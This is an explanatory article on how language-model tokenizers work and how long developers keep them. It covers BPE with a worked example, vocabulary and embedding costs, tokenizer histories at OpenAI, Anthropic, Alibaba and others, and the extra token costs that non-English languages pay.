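# How tokenizer choices persist across generations of language models

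## What is a tokenizer, and which parts of a model depend on it?

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that turns text into tokens, the numbered units that a large language model takes as input and produces as output. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens and their numbers. The model handles only the numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next, and software turns the chosen numbers back into text.

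Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, then leave it unchanged. Many reuse it in later models, so a decision about how to split text can remain in use after the model it was made for has been replaced. The tokenizer also affects pricing, because companies charge by the token, and the context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), which is measured in tokens. Two of the model's matrices also have shapes that depend on the vocabulary size.

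### From text to token numbers

Computers store text as bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025). The sample paragraph in their *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, which includes emoji, has 533 characters and 608 bytes. A model could work on the bytes directly, with a vocabulary of 256, but the sequences would be very long. Long sequences require a lot of computation in a transformer, the standard design of language model, because it relates each token to the ones before it. Most developers therefore accept a larger vocabulary to get shorter sequences.

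The most widely used way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Their published code includes a sample small enough to work through by hand: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Each word starts as single letters followed by an end-of-word mark, written here as ·. At this stage, the sample has 11 different symbols and is 95 symbols long.

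| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Length of the text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 86 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 77 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 68 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 61 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 54 |

(Where pairs tie, the code takes the one it comes to first. At the first step *s + t* and *t + ·* also occur nine times.)

Five merges give a vocabulary of 16 tokens. If the starting symbols are numbered 0 to 10, the merged tokens are numbered 11 to 15 in the order of their creation. To encode *lowest*, which is not in the sample, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them: *es*, *est*, *est·*, *lo*, *low*. The result is two tokens, *low* and *est·*, which the model receives as the numbers 15 and 13. *Newer* is no more unusual than *lowest*, but none of the five merges applies to it, so it stays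 in six pieces. BPE uses fewer tokens for text made of letter sequences that were common in its sample.

The table also shows two wasted vocabulary entries, *es* and *est*, which remain even though every occurrence of them in the sample has become part of *est·*. Sennrich and colleagues mention a real case from their training text, where *safeguar* remained after every occurrence of it had become part of *safeguard*. A model trained on the same text would have an entry for *safeguar* but no examples to learn it from.

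Production tokenizers run the same procedure with tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, usually starting from the 256 byte values. The words in the toy sample were already separated, but production tokenizers need to split the text first, a step called pre-tokenization. Hand-written patterns cut the text at places such as spaces and punctuation, and merges cannot cross a cut. *LLBPE* (2026) describes this step in the tokenizer libraries of OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company behind the most common open-source model tools. The space normally stays attached to the word after it, so "hello world" becomes "hello" and " world". A few recent designs, including SuperBPE, allow some merges across these cuts, so a token can span several words.

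The numbers a tokenizer outputs are arbitrary labels. Karpathy and Turgutlu give 15496, 995 as the encoding of "Hello world" for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) gives 9906, 1917 for SmolLM3, a small open model. Both tokenizers split the phrase at the same place, but neither model could correctly process the other's input.

### Other ways to cut the same text

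The main alternative to BPE is Unigram, which Kudo proposed for machine translation in *Subword Regularization* (2018). BPE builds up its vocabulary from a small set of tokens, whereas Unigram starts with a large set of candidates and prunes it. Each token x has a probability p(x). The probability of a segmentation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …, and the tokenizer picks the most probable one. Each round of pruning re-estimates the token probabilities, calculates how much less probable the sample text would be without each token, and keeps, for example, the 80% of tokens whose removal would lower that probability most. It never removes single characters. Since Unigram assigns a probability to every possible segmentation, a developer can also sample different segmentations of the same sentence during training, which was Kudo's purpose. Without this sampling,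 Unigram and BPE gave almost the same translation quality in Kudo's tests.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that BPE always turns the same text into the same tokens, even though the number of other sequences that decode to that text grows exponentially with its length. The toy vocabulary allows three ways to spell the first half of *lowest* (*l o w*, *lo w*, *low*) and four ways to spell the second, so twelve in all. The tokenizer produces only one of these, called the canonical segmentation, and the training text contains no others. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a trained model still gives the other eleven some probability. Anyone who can feed token numbers directly to the model can use those eleven as input.

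Characters absent from the tokenizer's sample need separate treatment. Older designs replace each of them with a single "unknown" token, which loses the original text. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, turns up to half of a text in a non-Latin script into unknowns. Byte fallback avoids this. The developer adds all 256 byte values to the vocabulary, and the tokenizer encodes any character without its own entry as bytes. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) sets character coverage to 99.99% and leaves the remaining rare characters to byte fallback. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that BPE merges do not apply to fallback bytes, so such a character takes one token per byte every time it appears. BPE that starts from bytes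 needs no fallback. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, report that most current open models use either byte fallback or BPE that starts from bytes.

Special tokens are vocabulary entries that developers add by hand instead of deriving them through merging. They mark the beginning or end of a sequence, or pad several texts to equal length. Chat models have more of them, such as markers that open and close the user's turn. The software around the tokenizer inserts these markers into a conversation before the model receives it, and the model learns from them where one speaker stops and the next begins. The model's ability to hold a conversation therefore depends partly on a few specific token numbers.

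### Where the tokenizer enters the model

A language model first uses a token number to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The matrix has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each row is that token's embedding, a list of d learned numbers, where d is the width of the vectors the model computes with. For token 15, the model fetches row 15 and from then on works with that vector instead of the number.

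The model's output also depends on the tokenizer. After the last layer, the model has a vector of d numbers, which it turns into a prediction using a second matrix that also has one row per token. Multiplying the vector by each row gives one score per token, and a standard formula converts the V scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Some models use the same matrix for input and output instead of two separate ones.

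Each matrix has V × d parameters. With V = 128,000 and d = 4,096, that is 524,288,000 parameters, or about 1.05 billion for two separate matrices. Together they would make up about 13% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and each additional token would add 8,192 parameters. Schaeffer and Koyejo show how much the tokenizer alone can change the total. In a set of models with the same 24 layers but different tokenizers, parameter counts ranged from 0.98 billion to 1.60 billion.

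No other part of a standard transformer has a size that depends on V, but the layers between the two matrices still depend on the tokenizer because they have adapted throughout training to the way it splits words. The rows of the two matrices also depend on the tokenizer's numbering. With a different tokenizer, row 15 would no longer stand for *low*. Câmara, who founded a company that builds language models, counts the tokenizer among the things a fine-tuned model inherits from its base, because changing it requires relearning the input layer.

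The tokenizer is trained on its own sample of text before the model's training begins, and it stays fixed while the model learns. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, a study of 54 tokenizers, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) used a standard tokenizer sample of 10 GB of text, roughly 37% English, 33% spread over 30 other languages, 15% mathematics and 15% code. They then froze each tokenizer and trained a model of about 1.27 billion parameters with it on 9.2 billion tokens. A language's share of the tokenizer's sample is chosen separately from its share of the model's training text, and the two need not match. They can differ widely when a developer reuses a tokenizer, because the vocabulary still reflects the old sample whatever the new model trains on.

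### How to measure a tokenizer

Three quantities come up constantly in work on tokenizers. The simplest is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

After five merges, the toy sample's 16 words become 54 tokens, so its fertility is about 3.4 tokens per word, down from 5.9 before any merging. A fertility of 1 means that the vocabulary contains every word of the text whole (*How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, 2020). *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured fertilities of 1.3 in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German for the tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

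Fertility works well for comparing tokenizers on one language and badly for comparing languages. Thai and Chinese do not put spaces between words, so Gubler counts characters there and gets 0.37 for Google's Gemma 3 on Thai, a figure that has no sensible relation to the 1.3 for English. The tokenization premium gets round the problem by holding the content constant. One takes the same text in two languages and divides:

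premium = tokens for the text in the language ÷ tokens for the text in English

A premium of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens, so it costs twice as much at a per-token price and fills twice as much of the context window. Câmara measured premiums on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 1.69 for Bengali under the GPT-4o tokenizer, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 1.56 for Bengali with the same tokenizer on other material. Premiums also vary with the translation. Câmara found 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the declaration with a single tokenizer, so differences of a few percent shouldn't be given much weight.

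Fertility and premium describe the tokenizer alone. To judge a model that uses it, researchers measure how well the model predicts text, and here the tokenizer gets in the way. The usual measure is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. But a tokenizer with long tokens asks for fewer and harder predictions. Guessing a whole word is harder than guessing its last letter, and the average loss per token goes up even if the model knows the language just as well. Bits per byte (BPB) divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can alter:

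BPB = (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

*Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest for compact language models, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. Suppose a model with the smaller vocabulary reaches a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a model with the larger one reaches 3.0. The last two rows of the table give the scores of untrained models that assign every token the same probability.

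| | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Loss per token (supposed) | 2.0 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Bits per byte | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Loss per token, untrained | 6.93 nats | 9.01 nats |
| Bits per byte, untrained | 4.17 | 3.51 |

The second model predicts the text slightly better than the first, even though its loss per token is about 50% higher. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) similarly argues that perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, penalizes any tokenizer that produces shorter sequences.

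As the bottom row shows, bits per byte is not perfectly neutral either, and Schaeffer and Koyejo argue this against much of the literature. An untrained model has a loss per token of log V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary scores best by that measure before training. Bits per byte should remove this advantage, but it favours a different vocabulary size instead. On English web text, untrained models with BPE vocabularies score best at around 24,000 tokens, because the tokenizer has already learned to give common strings their own tokens, and so even random guessing over its vocabulary favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo grant that bits per byte properly measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text. Comparisons between languages need more care because scripts differ in their bytes per character, so Meister and colleagues also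 report bits per sentence on translated text.

Models that share a tokenizer have directly comparable perplexities. *The Pile* (2021) could compare the perplexities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 without conversion because OpenAI used the same vocabulary for both.

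## How long do tokenizers last, and when are they replaced?

Developers tend to keep a tokenizer for between one and four years, across models that differ widely in size and purpose. OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes its tokenizers as code in its tiktoken library. Version 0.12.0, from October 2025, defines each encoding (OpenAI's word for a vocabulary and its splitting rules) and maps model names to encodings. The Linux distribution openSUSE hosts a copy, *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds training details for the company's open models.

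Other developers publish less about their tokenizers. Anthropic mentioned a new tokenizer when it announced Claude Opus 4.7 and later listed the models that share it in a migration guide, but it gave no vocabulary size in either document. Alibaba's Qwen team gives the vocabulary size on the Qwen3.5 model card.

| Developer | Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | First model | Latest model in the source | Source |
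|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt2, r50k_base | 50,257 | GPT-2 | text-davinci-001 | openSUSE |
| OpenAI | p50k_base | 50,281 | Codex | text-davinci-003 | openSUSE |
| OpenAI | cl100k_base | 100,277 | text-embedding-ada-002 | text-embedding-3 | openSUSE |
| OpenAI | o200k_base | 200,019 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | openSUSE |
| OpenAI | o200k_harmony | 201,088 | gpt-oss | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 tokenizer | not given | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | Anthropic |
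| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 tokenizer | 248,320 | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | Qwen |

(For OpenAI the size is the highest token number plus one, which is how tiktoken counts. A few of the numbers have no token. Qwen's figure includes padding, which means rows added to bring the matrix to a convenient size for the hardware.)

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI built a vocabulary for GPT-2 in 2019 and used it again for GPT-3 a year later, although the largest GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI's tokenizer library lists the two versions under different names, but they have the same size and splitting rules. For Codex, its first family of programming models, OpenAI added 24 entries for runs of spaces, which are common in indented code, and kept the old entries' numbers unchanged.

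The next vocabulary, cl100k, was a true replacement. In the library's tests, "hello world" has the token IDs 31373 and 995 under GPT-2's tokenizer, and 15339 and 1917 under cl100k. OpenAI first used cl100k at the end of 2022 in a model that turns text into vectors for search, then in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in March 2023. It introduced the 200,000-entry o200k with GPT-4o in May 2024.

Both times, OpenAI rewrote the pre-tokenization rules as well as the list of tokens. GPT-2's rules keep a run of digits of any length in one piece, and the merges then determine where it is split. The cl100k rules allow at most three digits in a piece. The o200k rules also split between a lowercase letter and a capital that follows it, so *camelCase* becomes *camel* and *Case*, and they keep *don't* whole where cl100k splits off the *'t*. Adding entries to an old vocabulary could not have produced these changes,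 because the rules split the text before any merges are applied.

The openSUSE copy assigns o200k to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them load the same vocabulary file, which the library checks against a stored hash to detect any changes. In a code comment, an engineer says they would have done a few things differently and thinks "you can allocate tokens more efficiently across languages", but OpenAI still kept the encoding for GPT-5.

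A model's name is a poor guide to which tokenizer it uses. The original *davinci* uses GPT-2's vocabulary, *text-davinci-003* uses the Codex version of that vocabulary, and *davinci-002* uses cl100k.

### Why the same tokenizer turns up again

A model trained from older weights normally inherits their tokenizer. When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4o, for example, tiktoken automatically assigns the new model GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k. OpenAI likewise built text-davinci-002, a general text model, on the programming model code-davinci-002, and both use the vocabulary with extra tokens for runs of spaces. The earlier text-davinci-001 uses a vocabulary without those tokens.

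An unchanged tokenizer does not show that a developer has kept the same base model (the model that comes out of pretraining, before any fine-tuning). OpenAI reused an old vocabulary when it trained GPT-3, and apparently did so again with GPT-4.5. According to a developer's blog post, *GPT 5.5 Spud doesnt quite have the big model smell* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-5.5 its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. The post adds that the releases between those two shared a base. If this account is right, GPT-5 kept the o200k tokenizer because it kept the weights, while GPT-4.5 kept it even though OpenAI was training a new base model.

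The open gpt-oss models are the best-documented example of the second kind. OpenAI pretrained them on trillions of tokens, and the larger one took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The company had no earlier weights to preserve, so it could have chosen any vocabulary, but it chose o200k again. The input and output matrices for that vocabulary hold 1.16 billion parameters in each model, which is 1% of the larger model and 5.5% of the smaller.

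For gpt-oss, OpenAI added special tokens to o200k for a chat format named harmony. The resulting encoding, o200k_harmony, has the same merges and splitting rules as o200k. The added tokens mark where a message starts and ends, whether it belongs to the model's reasoning or its final answer, and where the model calls a tool. About ten of the special tokens are in use so far. More than a thousand others are reserved, so OpenAI can introduce new markers later without changing the shape of the matrices. Ordinary text produces the same tokens under both encodings, so it makes sense to treat them as one tokenizer when counting lifetimes.

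OpenAI had done something similar before. Its editing models use a variant of the Codex vocabulary that adds only three special tokens, for filling in the middle of a text.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, Summerville wrote in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (2026) that it uses "the same tokenizer family" as GPT-5.4. Summerville works for OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and sees their token counts, but the article gives no evidence for the statement. If it is correct, and GPT-5.5 really is a new base model, then OpenAI has kept o200k through another fresh pretraining run.

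OpenAI's public code does not settle the matter. Version 0.12.0 of tiktoken is older than GPT-5.5 and returns an error for that name. The changelog for version 0.13.0, shown in a May update notice (GitHub, 2026), lists speed improvements and bug fixes but no new encoding. Earlier changelogs announced the encoding for GPT-4 and support for GPT-4o, so the omission is some evidence against a new encoding. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI evidently removes some things from the library before publishing it. One of the fixes in 0.13.0 concerns "incomplete redaction of experimental code".

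OpenRouter's billing figures give a better check, though Summerville collected them for another purpose. OpenAI doubled its price per token with GPT-5.5. If it had also switched to a tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens, the same text would have cost about 2.6 times as much. OpenRouter measured cost against its own token count, which does not depend on OpenAI's tokenizer. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, where the typical answer was only 7% longer than before, the cost rose by 92%, a little less than double. So the number of tokens per text probably did not change much. Shorter hidden reasoning or more reuse of stored prompts could have masked a large change, and a new vocabulary that was equally compact would not have affected these figures.

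There is less evidence about GPT-6's tokenizer. OpenAI's migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, covers changes to tool calls, reasoning settings and prompt caching, but does not mention a tokenizer. OpenAI's guide to token counting uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples but names no encoding, and it recommends a counting service that runs on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* recommends looking up a model's encoding in tiktoken and warns that models can tokenize the same text differently. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) shows that the library's documentation still used o200k as its example in August 2026, but a documentation example is weak evidence about a particular model. My best reading is that GPT-6 kept the previous tokenizer, since a migration guide would usually warn about a jump in token counts.

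Outsiders can often identify a tokenizer from token counts alone. In February 2026 an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on a public service, and *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) compared its token counts for short test strings with those of known tokenizers. The digits 123456789012345 took nine tokens, which matched only GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A string of three emoji took seven tokens, compared with nine for GLM-4. The post concluded that Pony Alpha was very likely a new Zhipu model with a slightly updated tokenizer. This method works only because developers keep their tokenizers for a long time. Outsiders could make the same comparison for GPT-6 with OpenAI's counting service and the public o200k file.

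### Two replacements in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic described "an updated tokenizer that improves how the model processes text" and warned that the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The price per token did not change.

The tokenizer in Opus 4.7 had already appeared in Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model for invited users only, which Anthropic had announced the week before. Anthropic's migration guide lists the same tokenizer for both models, and for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic therefore introduced the tokenizer across several model lines within a short time, and then kept it unchanged.

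This replacement was unusual in two ways. First, it came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whereas OpenAI kept its tokenizer from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Opus 4.7 had its own pretraining run. If it did not, Anthropic must have moved an already trained model to the new tokenizer, which is possible but takes further training. Second, the new tokenizer splits texts into more tokens. A larger vocabulary normally reduces the number of tokens, and OpenAI enlarged its vocabulary both times it changed tokenizers. A smaller vocabulary or stricter pre-tokenization rules would increase the number, but the announcement does not explain which change Anthropic made.

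Alibaba's replacement followed the more familiar pattern of enlarging the vocabulary. Its Qwen models had used about 150,000 entries since 2023, and Qwen3.5 raised that to about 250,000. On the model card, Qwen reports support for 201 languages and dialects. The larger vocabulary takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. The 4-billion-parameter version represents each entry as a vector of 2,560 numbers and uses one matrix for both input and output. That matrix has about 636 million parameters, roughly 16% of the total, and about 250 million of them come from the entries added since the previous generation.

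Alibaba changed much else in Qwen3.5 at the same time, including the architecture and the use of images and text together from an early stage of training. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the tokenizer caused the model's better scores in many languages.

### Other developers and borrowed vocabularies

Meta has replaced its tokenizer about once a year. Its vocabulary is commonly reported as 32,000 entries for Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023, about 128,000 for Llama 3 in 2024 and about 202,000 for Llama 4 in 2025. Within a year, Mistral went from 32,000 entries in its first model to about 131,000 in Mistral Nemo. DeepSeek moved from about 100,000 to about 129,000 between V2 and V3 in 2024, and its reasoning model R1, which was trained starting from V3's weights, kept V3's vocabulary. Google's open Gemma models started at 256,000 entries, more than most competitors have now, and Gemma 3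 adopted the 262,000-entry tokenizer of Google's commercial Gemini 2.0.

Software that supports many models reflects how widely one vocabulary can be used. The independent library described in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.3.0* includes one encoding each for Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, though this record is incomplete, since Meta alone has had three.

Some vocabularies stay in use after the company that made them drops them, because other developers have adopted them. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used GPT-2's vocabulary for its open model GPT-J in 2021, and Meta used it for OPT in 2022. Microsoft used the Llama 2 tokenizer for the smallest of its Phi-3 models in 2024. Some developers also enlarge the vocabulary they adopt. Alibaba started the first Qwen vocabulary from cl100k and added Chinese entries, and Meta combined about 100,000 of OpenAI's tokens with 28,000 of its own for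 Llama 3.

This borrowing is visible in the token numbers. The token " world" is number 1917 in both OpenAI's cl100k and SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model, because SmolLM3 uses a tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3, which inherited OpenAI's numbering.

A developer who borrows a tokenizer takes on a vocabulary built from someone else's sample of text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace a known fault to the separation between building a tokenizer and training a model. Some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in the training text, and they can cause strange behaviour when a user types them. The fault can also occur when one company does both, but a borrower has no control over the tokenizer's sample.

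### Typical lifetimes

OpenAI used GPT-2's vocabulary in new text models for nearly four years, counting the version with extra spaces. Its successor, cl100k, was the tokenizer of the company's leading models for 14 months, from the release of GPT-4 to that of GPT-4o. OpenAI then used o200k for at least 15 months, up to GPT-5, and for about two years if GPT-5.5 also uses it. Qwen's first vocabulary lasted roughly two and a half years, and Meta's vocabularies lasted about one year each. These figures cover only use in new models. A tokenizer stays in use as long as anyone runs a model that needs it, which may be much longer for open models.

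Replacement tokenizers have usually had larger vocabularies, and developers have often said they aimed to cover more languages. OpenAI's replacements also changed the rules for splitting text. Switching is easiest when a developer pretrains a new model, but OpenAI did not switch for GPT-3, GPT-4.5 or gpt-oss. Version numbers predict very little about tokenizer changes, since Opus 4.7 brought a new tokenizer in a minor release while GPT-5 kept an existing one in a major release.

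## How much more do some languages pay, in money and in context?

If a developer keeps a tokenizer for three years, a page of Hindi or Greek takes the same number of tokens throughout. Some languages need more tokens for the same content, so their speakers pay more and fit less of it into a model's context. With current tokenizers, the extra cost ranges from nothing for Chinese on some models to more than tenfold for a few languages in less common scripts.

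### The 2023 findings

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) counted the tokens in each language's version of FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences translated into 200 languages. With cl100k, GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese and German were among the closest to English but still needed about 50% more tokens. Bulgarian needed 2.6 times as many as English, Standard Arabic 3.0, Burmese 11.7, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15.1. GPT-2's tokenizer was worse for most of these languages, reaching 18.8 times for Shan.

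Tokenizers made for other languages favoured English too. With the tokenizer of CamemBERT, a French model, English took 1.20 times as many tokens as French. Catalan took 1.59 times as many, even though it is much more closely related to French. Petrov and colleagues think the likely cause is the English that appears in documents written in other languages.

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how token counts affect what users pay for OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages. They found that speakers of many of these languages paid more and got poorer results. Many of these speakers live in regions where the service was already less affordable.

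OpenAI moved its main models off cl100k in 2024, so these figures are inaccurate for its current chat models. They still apply to text-embedding-3, a model for search that kept cl100k.

### Current premiums

The change from cl100k to o200k helped most languages a great deal. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran both tokenizers on the FLORES-200 sentences for 25 combinations of language and script used in India. The last column gives their token counts for a model from Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds its tokenizers for these languages.

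| Tokenization premium | GPT-4 (cl100k) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 (o200k) | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 1.53 |

Malayalam went from nearly nine times the English token count to about twice. Odia improved but still needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali. Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, did not improve. These high counts are avoidable, since Sarvam's figures show that one vocabulary of 262,144 entries handles both Odia and Santali with less than twice the English count.

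Differences between developers are now larger than most differences between languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, used 1,997 English news sentences with professional translations:

| Premium on news text | OpenAI o200k | Gemma 3 | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
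| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 |

Chinese took 1.9 times as many tokens as English under GPT-4's tokenizer, but it now takes fewer than French on most models and slightly fewer than English on DeepSeek's. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, takes 2.4 to 14.3 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual models, reports similar ratios, with about 13 for Khmer on Mistral's tokenizer and at most 3.4 for any script on Google's.

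Some of these columns describe rather old vocabularies. Serval got identical counts from Mistral Nemo, a 2024 model, and from Mistral Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Small 4, so a Khmer speaker's text takes as many tokens in these current Mistral models as it did in the 2024 one. DeepSeek has also kept its vocabulary. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokenizer files of V3 and V4.1-Flash and found that only the special tokens differ. The Qwen3 column is out of date for Alibaba's newer models, because Qwen3.5 has a larger vocabulary.

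Premiums for African languages have also fallen but remain high. *The African Language Tax*, a 2026 comparison on FLORES text, puts their mean premium at 3.31 under cl100k and 2.38 under the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, across the same set of languages. The premium for Amharic, which has a non-Latin script, fell from 9.68 to 2.47. The average fell much less because many African languages use the Latin alphabet and started from a lower premium.

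*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that languages with few speakers fall into a low-premium group with Latin scripts and a high-premium group with other scripts. Some Latin-script languages are exceptions. Mizo's premium stays between 1.8 and 2.1 under every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tried, and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* gives 2.37 for Yoruba under GPT-4o's tokenizer, more than for Bengali or Tamil. Yoruba uses accents to mark tone and dots under some letters, and tokenizer vocabularies may cover these combinations poorly. The Yoruba text was machine-translated programming help, so the exact figure may not carry over to ordinary prose.

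*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, under six tokenizers. The average was 1.23 in English, 1.52 in French, 2.25 in Polish and 3.09 in Greek. Greek varied most, from 2.29 under Llama 4 to 5.73 under Qwen3. Fertility overstates how many more tokens a language like Finnish needs, because Finnish puts into one word what English spreads over several. Ukrainian, at 2.66, took about 17% more tokens per word than Czech, a related language with similar grammar. Ovcharov suspects that developers trained their tokenizers on too little Ukrainian.

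The most dramatic number in recent work comes from *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), which compares 24 tokenizers on 15 languages and reports that GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. But Japanese has no spaces between words, and Chiu counts everything between two spaces as one word, so many of these "words" are whole sentences. Chiu also compares tokens per character, using Wikipedia articles that are not translations of each other. That method overstates the premium for Japanese and Chinese, where a character carries more meaning than a letter does.

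Chiu's Russian figure for GPT-2, 14.9 times English, is impossible. GPT-2 uses 0.198 tokens per English character, so the figure implies almost three tokens per Russian letter, but a Russian letter is only two bytes and can't be split into more than two tokens. Chiu's text and table also give different ratios for Chinese under Qwen2.5 (1.1 and 2.4). Changes within one language are still usable because the articles stay the same. From GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 2, the ratio to English in tokens per character fell from 6.4 to 1.8 for Hindi and from 6.9 to 1.5 for Thai, but only from 8.8 to 3.7 for Japanese.

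### Why the same content takes more tokens

BPE merges the most frequent pairs, so a language that is rare in the tokenizer's training text gets few long tokens. Serval tested this by training BPE tokenizers with 50,000 entries each on 48 MB of European Parliament proceedings in French and English, varying only the share of French. With no French in the training text, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from a quarter to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

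So a modest share is enough to remove most of the penalty, at least with two languages that share an alphabet. But a commercial vocabulary has to cover a hundred languages as well as code, so a small language may get almost no entries. With o200k, Odia needs 5.01 times as many tokens as English, while Bengali needs 1.72 times as many. Both scripts take three bytes per character and attach vowel signs to consonants in the same way, and o200k applies the same splitting rules to both, so the most plausible explanation is that OpenAI's sample contained much more Bengali.

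A large vocabulary does not help a language that has few entries in it. Ovcharov compared how six tokenizers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Llama 3.3, with 128,000 entries, used four tokens. DeepSeek V3, with about the same number, used eight, and Qwen3, with 151,000, used nine.

Training share does not fully explain the gaps. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 tokenizers covering 97 languages, each trained on a single language. No language shared a vocabulary with English, yet token counts for the same content still differed. Vocabulary size and pre-tokenization affected the differences, but the similarity between training and test text did not. Giving every language a larger vocabulary did not remove the gaps, but choosing a different size for each language reduced them considerably.

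Tokenizers can also improve for other languages without getting worse for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's that includes tokens spanning several words. It needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on English and on 161 of 204 languages. It is still unknown whether a model trained with it would be any good.

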